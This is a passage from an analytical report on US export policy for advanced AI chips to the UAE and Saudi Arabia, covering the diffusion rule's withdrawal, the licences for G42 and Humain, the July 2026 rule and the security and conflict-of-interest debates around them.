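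The dates only loosely support the critics' inference about the caps. Talks on the stake had probably begun before the rule was public, because the contract followed the rule so quickly, but the UAE had wanted more chips since well before the rule. The stablecoin announcement came after Reuters had reported that the White House might scrap the tiers. The allegation is more serious for the mid-May chip agreement, which benefited Sheikh Tahnoon's own company, than for the rule's withdrawal, which covered every Tier 2 country. Even without a bargain, there was a conflict of interest, because Sheikh Tahnoon was seeking a decision from a government whose president and envoy had relatives in business with him.

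### Why the administration withdrew the rule

The case for Gulf influence rests mainly on the March visit and the pledge that followed it. The administration had a reason to please the UAE, and announcing the withdrawal as Trump landed in Riyadh was a convenient way to please his hosts. BIS also gave damaged diplomatic relations as one of its reasons. But other partners and allies had protested too, and Switzerland had hired lobbyists to change its tier. The 15 May deadline, which Biden's officials had set in January, is also a simpler explanation for the timing. An administration that did not want to enforce the caps had to act by then, whether or not the president was travelling.

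The companies' objections were public two months before Sheikh Tahnoon's visit, and BIS's complaints about innovation and regulatory burdens closely matched theirs. Combs reported that the White House was considering relief after several months of lobbying by Nvidia, Microsoft and others. This is good evidence that officials heard the companies, but the new administration was hostile to Biden's AI policies and might have reached the same view without them.

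BIS said it withdrew the rule because it was "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Its later conduct partly supports this. The November 2026 rule kept licence requirements for many countries and added them for five more, including Malaysia and Singapore. The administration was therefore willing to restrict chip sales by country, and seems to have objected specifically to the caps and tiers. On the other hand, Trump had still taken no public position in mid-April, and BIS dropped the replacement it had promised. Microsoft and Nvidia argued that the rule helped China. The announcement also did not make that argument, although the warning about Huawei's chips on the same day suggests that BIS had the competition in mind.

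All three explanations fit the timing of events. Internal memos or testimony about what Trump and Lutnick heard, and when, might help distinguish between them. The breadth of the decision is more informative than the timing. The White House was reportedly considering an exception for the UAE, which would have rewarded Abu Dhabi and kept the caps as leverage over everyone else. Instead, it dropped the caps for all of Tier 2, as the companies wanted and as officials who disliked the whole system would have done. The administration would therefore probably have withdrawn the rule without the Emirati pledge. Gulf pressure better explains the administration's interest in agreements with individual governments, in which a country with $1.4 trillion to offer had an obvious advantage.

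## The chip deals and export licences that followed

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, Trump met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi. During the visit, the two governments announced a partnership on AI. The Saudi company Humain had announced large chip purchases earlier that week. But buyers in both countries still needed export licences, and the Commerce Department took six months to approve chips for Humain and the UAE's G42. The chips delivered since then seem to be a small fraction of those announced.

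### The May 2025 agreements

The largest project in the UAE partnership is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. It would be the biggest such site outside the United States (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). G42 is developing a one-gigawatt part of the campus, called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies.

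Unnamed sources told Bloomberg during the negotiations that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027 (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the country would get the rest.

The sources said G42 could buy computing power equal to between 1 million and 1.5 million H100s over the lifetime of the deal. If that lifetime was the three years from 2025 to 2027, G42's share would be 300,000 chips, so each new chip would equal roughly three to five H100s. All 1.5 million chips in the deal would then have 100 to 150 times the computing power of the 50,000 H100s allowed under the abandoned national cap.

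That comparison overstates the change, because the diffusion rule would have let approved American companies build in the UAE outside the cap. It is fairer to look at G42 alone. Its share would have been 20 to 30 times the national cap, but only about four times what the sources said it could have bought under the diffusion rule. The amount the sources gave is consistent with the allowance for a national validated end user, a status G42 never had the chance to obtain.

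Humain's deals were with the chip companies Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia said Humain would build data centres with up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, using several hundred thousand Nvidia chips and starting with 18,000. The AMD deal was worth $10 billion and covered another 500 megawatts over five years, according to Fortune (2025). Washington was considering a separate agreement to give Saudi Arabia more chips, but no annual figure like the UAE's emerged in May.

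### Why shipments stalled

Under the 2023 licence requirement, BIS still had to approve named buyers in both countries. In mid-May it was unclear what security conditions the administration would set for the UAE, or whether they would stop data centres there from training Chinese companies' models on American chips.

The campus also lacked customers. In early September, G42 was still negotiating with Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI and had no agreements, according to a person with knowledge of the talks cited in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). G42 also wanted to buy some of its chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. All three are American, so buying from them would have reduced G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

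In October 2025 the US approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies operating there. This let part of the project go ahead while officials put off the harder decision of whether an Emirati company could own the chips.

After visiting the Gulf that month, the analyst Rachel Ziemba wrote that Saudi deals seemed "to be stalling even more". Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* quotes her suggestion that Trump might be more interested in selling chips just below the top level to China, which could bring the US government revenue.

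G42 responded by stressing security in its talks with American officials. It had already removed Huawei's equipment for the Microsoft deal. Humain promised not to buy from Huawei, which was probably easier for a company founded that May than it had been for G42.

### The November 2025 licences and the first deliveries

The Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were among Nvidia's most powerful chips. In return, the companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not list. BIS would monitor compliance.

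Each approval covered 35,000 chips, equivalent to between 105,000 and 175,000 H100s at three to five H100s per chip. Even the lower figure exceeds the doubled national cap, but 35,000 chips was only about a third of G42's reported annual share.

Humain's approval was even smaller relative to its plans. On the same day, the company announced that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. But the revised plan included sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, so the total does not show how many chips Humain meant to import into Saudi Arabia.

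| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or reported | 500,000 chips a year until 2027, a fifth of them for G42 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some for US sites; 500 megawatts of AMD chips |
| Licensed in late 2025 | Chips for American companies in October; up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent for G42 in November | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent for Humain in November |
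| Delivered | A first batch, confirmed in May 2026 | A first shipment, confirmed in December 2025 |

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the Saudi delivery on LinkedIn, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). Humain has since deployed a cluster of Nvidia chips for the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, but Middle East AI News calls it a small fraction of what the company has committed to build.

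The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* includes confirmation from the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, that chips had been delivered to the UAE, but does not include the number. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said in January that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE into operation.

### G42's monitoring system

By February 2026 G42 was building a system to show American officials how it used US chips. The embassy describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster, down to individual tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. Officials could then check in real time that only authorised customers were using the chips.

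Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to this voluntarily. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that he said the system might also suit other members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on technology supply chains. The UAE had joined the group in January.

The system addresses remote access, which counting the chips in a building would not detect. However, G42 operates it, so American officials would need an independent way to check its data. An authorised customer could also be acting for someone else, which a record of computing jobs might not reveal.

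### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave some buyers in the UAE access to AI chips without a licence. It published the rule in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS moved the UAE from two restricted groups, D:3 and D:4, to the favoured Country Group A:5.

The UAE is an unusual member of A:5, because it belongs to none of the four main international export-control regimes, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). BIS dealt with this by vetting individual buyers. It kept the chip licence requirement for the UAE as a whole and exempted only these:

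- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42**, until 6 April 2027.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The final recipient and all end users must be on the list. *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) says the new country status "does not by itself free up AI chip exports". Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

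Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that the rule sets no publicly stated limit on how many chips G42 can buy. The company could buy from Nvidia on these terms for nine months. Eighteen months earlier, the Biden administration had set a ceiling for the whole country.

BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers, but it did not exempt the fund. It gave no reason in that sentence for singling out MGX. The statement appears in the explanation that accompanies the rule, not in the regulations, so it indicates how BIS intends to use its discretion but does not guarantee MGX a licence.

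In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave defence reasons first, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the US war against Iran. In the rule, BIS also mentioned more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the May 2025 partnership and the UAE's own export controls. BIS stations an export control officer in the country and works with local authorities to stop diversion.

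BIS said the UAE also committed to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

### Sheikh Tahnoon's approach and G42's ownership

Sheikh Tahnoon helped to win the new terms. The Jerusalem Post cites a Wall Street Journal report that he and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the Iran war began. They took India as their model, because it had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. The war gave Sheikh Tahnoon a military argument to add to the investment pledge of March 2025, and BIS's stated reasons closely matched that argument.

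The rule's deadline gives G42 a reason to change its ownership. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS did not define "US company". The test could be where G42 is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns most of its shares, and G42 would have to change more under some of these tests than others.

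People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary, another option was to set up a new company in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions.

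Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, already own shares in G42 alongside Mubadala. A majority sale would go much further, because American owners could control the board and would answer to American courts. But the data centres and their staff would stay in Abu Dhabi, and Sheikh Tahnoon's influence over the company would depend on the terms of the sale. A missed deadline might not end G42's access to chips, since BIS could extend its approval or grant it ordinary licences.

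### What Saudi Arabia still lacks

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent list of exempt buyers, so Humain would need another decision from BIS to buy more than its November 2025 approval allows.

Humain's latest plan is much smaller than those it announced earlier. In October 2026, it and Nvidia said they would deploy about 27,000 chips and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The first phase was due to start by the end of the year, with large-scale deployments from mid-2027. Humain might be able to complete this plan without another licence if it has not used most of its existing approval and the new chips are no more powerful than GB300s.

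American customers are part of Humain's strategy. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. In November 2025, Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for xAI. American customers may make licences easier to get, given that Washington approved chips for American companies in the UAE before approving any for G42.

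Besides the AMD deal, Humain agreed to use chips from Qualcomm, another American supplier, for 200 megawatts of capacity and formed a partnership with Groq, an American chip start-up. These deals protect Humain against shortages at Nvidia more than against the US government refusing export licences.

Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, now also owns 49% of Humain after closing a $2.6 billion deal, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The investment gives Humain a rich shareholder, but it could raise questions in Washington because Aramco has spoken openly about using models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Saudi Arabia's agreements with China on defence technology, which Fortune also mentions, are probably a more serious concern for export officials, because running a Chinese model does not put American chips in Chinese hands.

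### The security debate

Opponents of the sales worry most that China could benefit through smuggled chips or computing power rented in Gulf data centres. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would cut its Chinese ties completely. In May 2025, Representative John Moolenaar called for "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement went ahead.

The July 2026 rule renewed these objections. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee published, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the US had intercepted communications about Chinese plans to use China's relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms. She also cited a Politico article reporting that government staff had warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead. As Warren describes them, the intercepts concern China's plans and do not establish that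 G42 helped.

Helberg told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its ties with China. Combs reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the new rule would strengthen AI security and called some commentary about it inaccurate. Neither man is disinterested, because Al Kaissi's company benefits directly from the rule and Helberg was defending his own administration's policy.

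BIS's capacity to check on G42 matters as much as G42's intentions. Five days after the rule took effect, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the head of BIS had described the agency's enforcement as understaffed. Because BIS examines fewer licence applications before chips leave the United States, it has to rely more on inspections and G42's own monitoring afterwards.

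Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, questioned whether the UAE's help against Iran was evidence that it could keep a data centre secure. The war has also exposed the sites to attack, and TNW reports that Iran has threatened Stargate UAE. An American majority owner would do little to reduce that danger.

Other critics object to building so much advanced computing power outside the United States, even in a friendly country. Supporters reply that American companies would use most of the chips and that Gulf money also pays for data centres in America. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, met Sheikh Tahnoon shortly before Trump's 2025 visit. He argued that China was catching up and that the country with the strongest network of partners would win. His argument is a good reason to sell chips to the Gulf, but it does not show how many G42 should own.

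The sentence about MGX drew the sharpest political criticism. Warren called it corrupt because MGX had used the Trump family's stablecoin to invest in Binance. In a statement released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she also cited the stake in World Liberty Financial and said Trump had made $263 million from that deal. The White House denied any conflict of interest. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, says the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced the decision. A regulation is unlikely to contain such evidence, though, and BIS could answer part of the criticism by explaining why it named MGX.

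Warren had already asked the Senate in February to condemn the chip sales and call for their reversal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). At a House hearing that month, Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had bought access it could not otherwise have had. He said the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway.

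In November 2026 Moolenaar called on Congress to put chip export controls in the annual defence bill, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged it to pass several bills on the subject. For now the executive branch decides on licences and can change the UAE's status or the list of exempt buyers without a vote in Congress.
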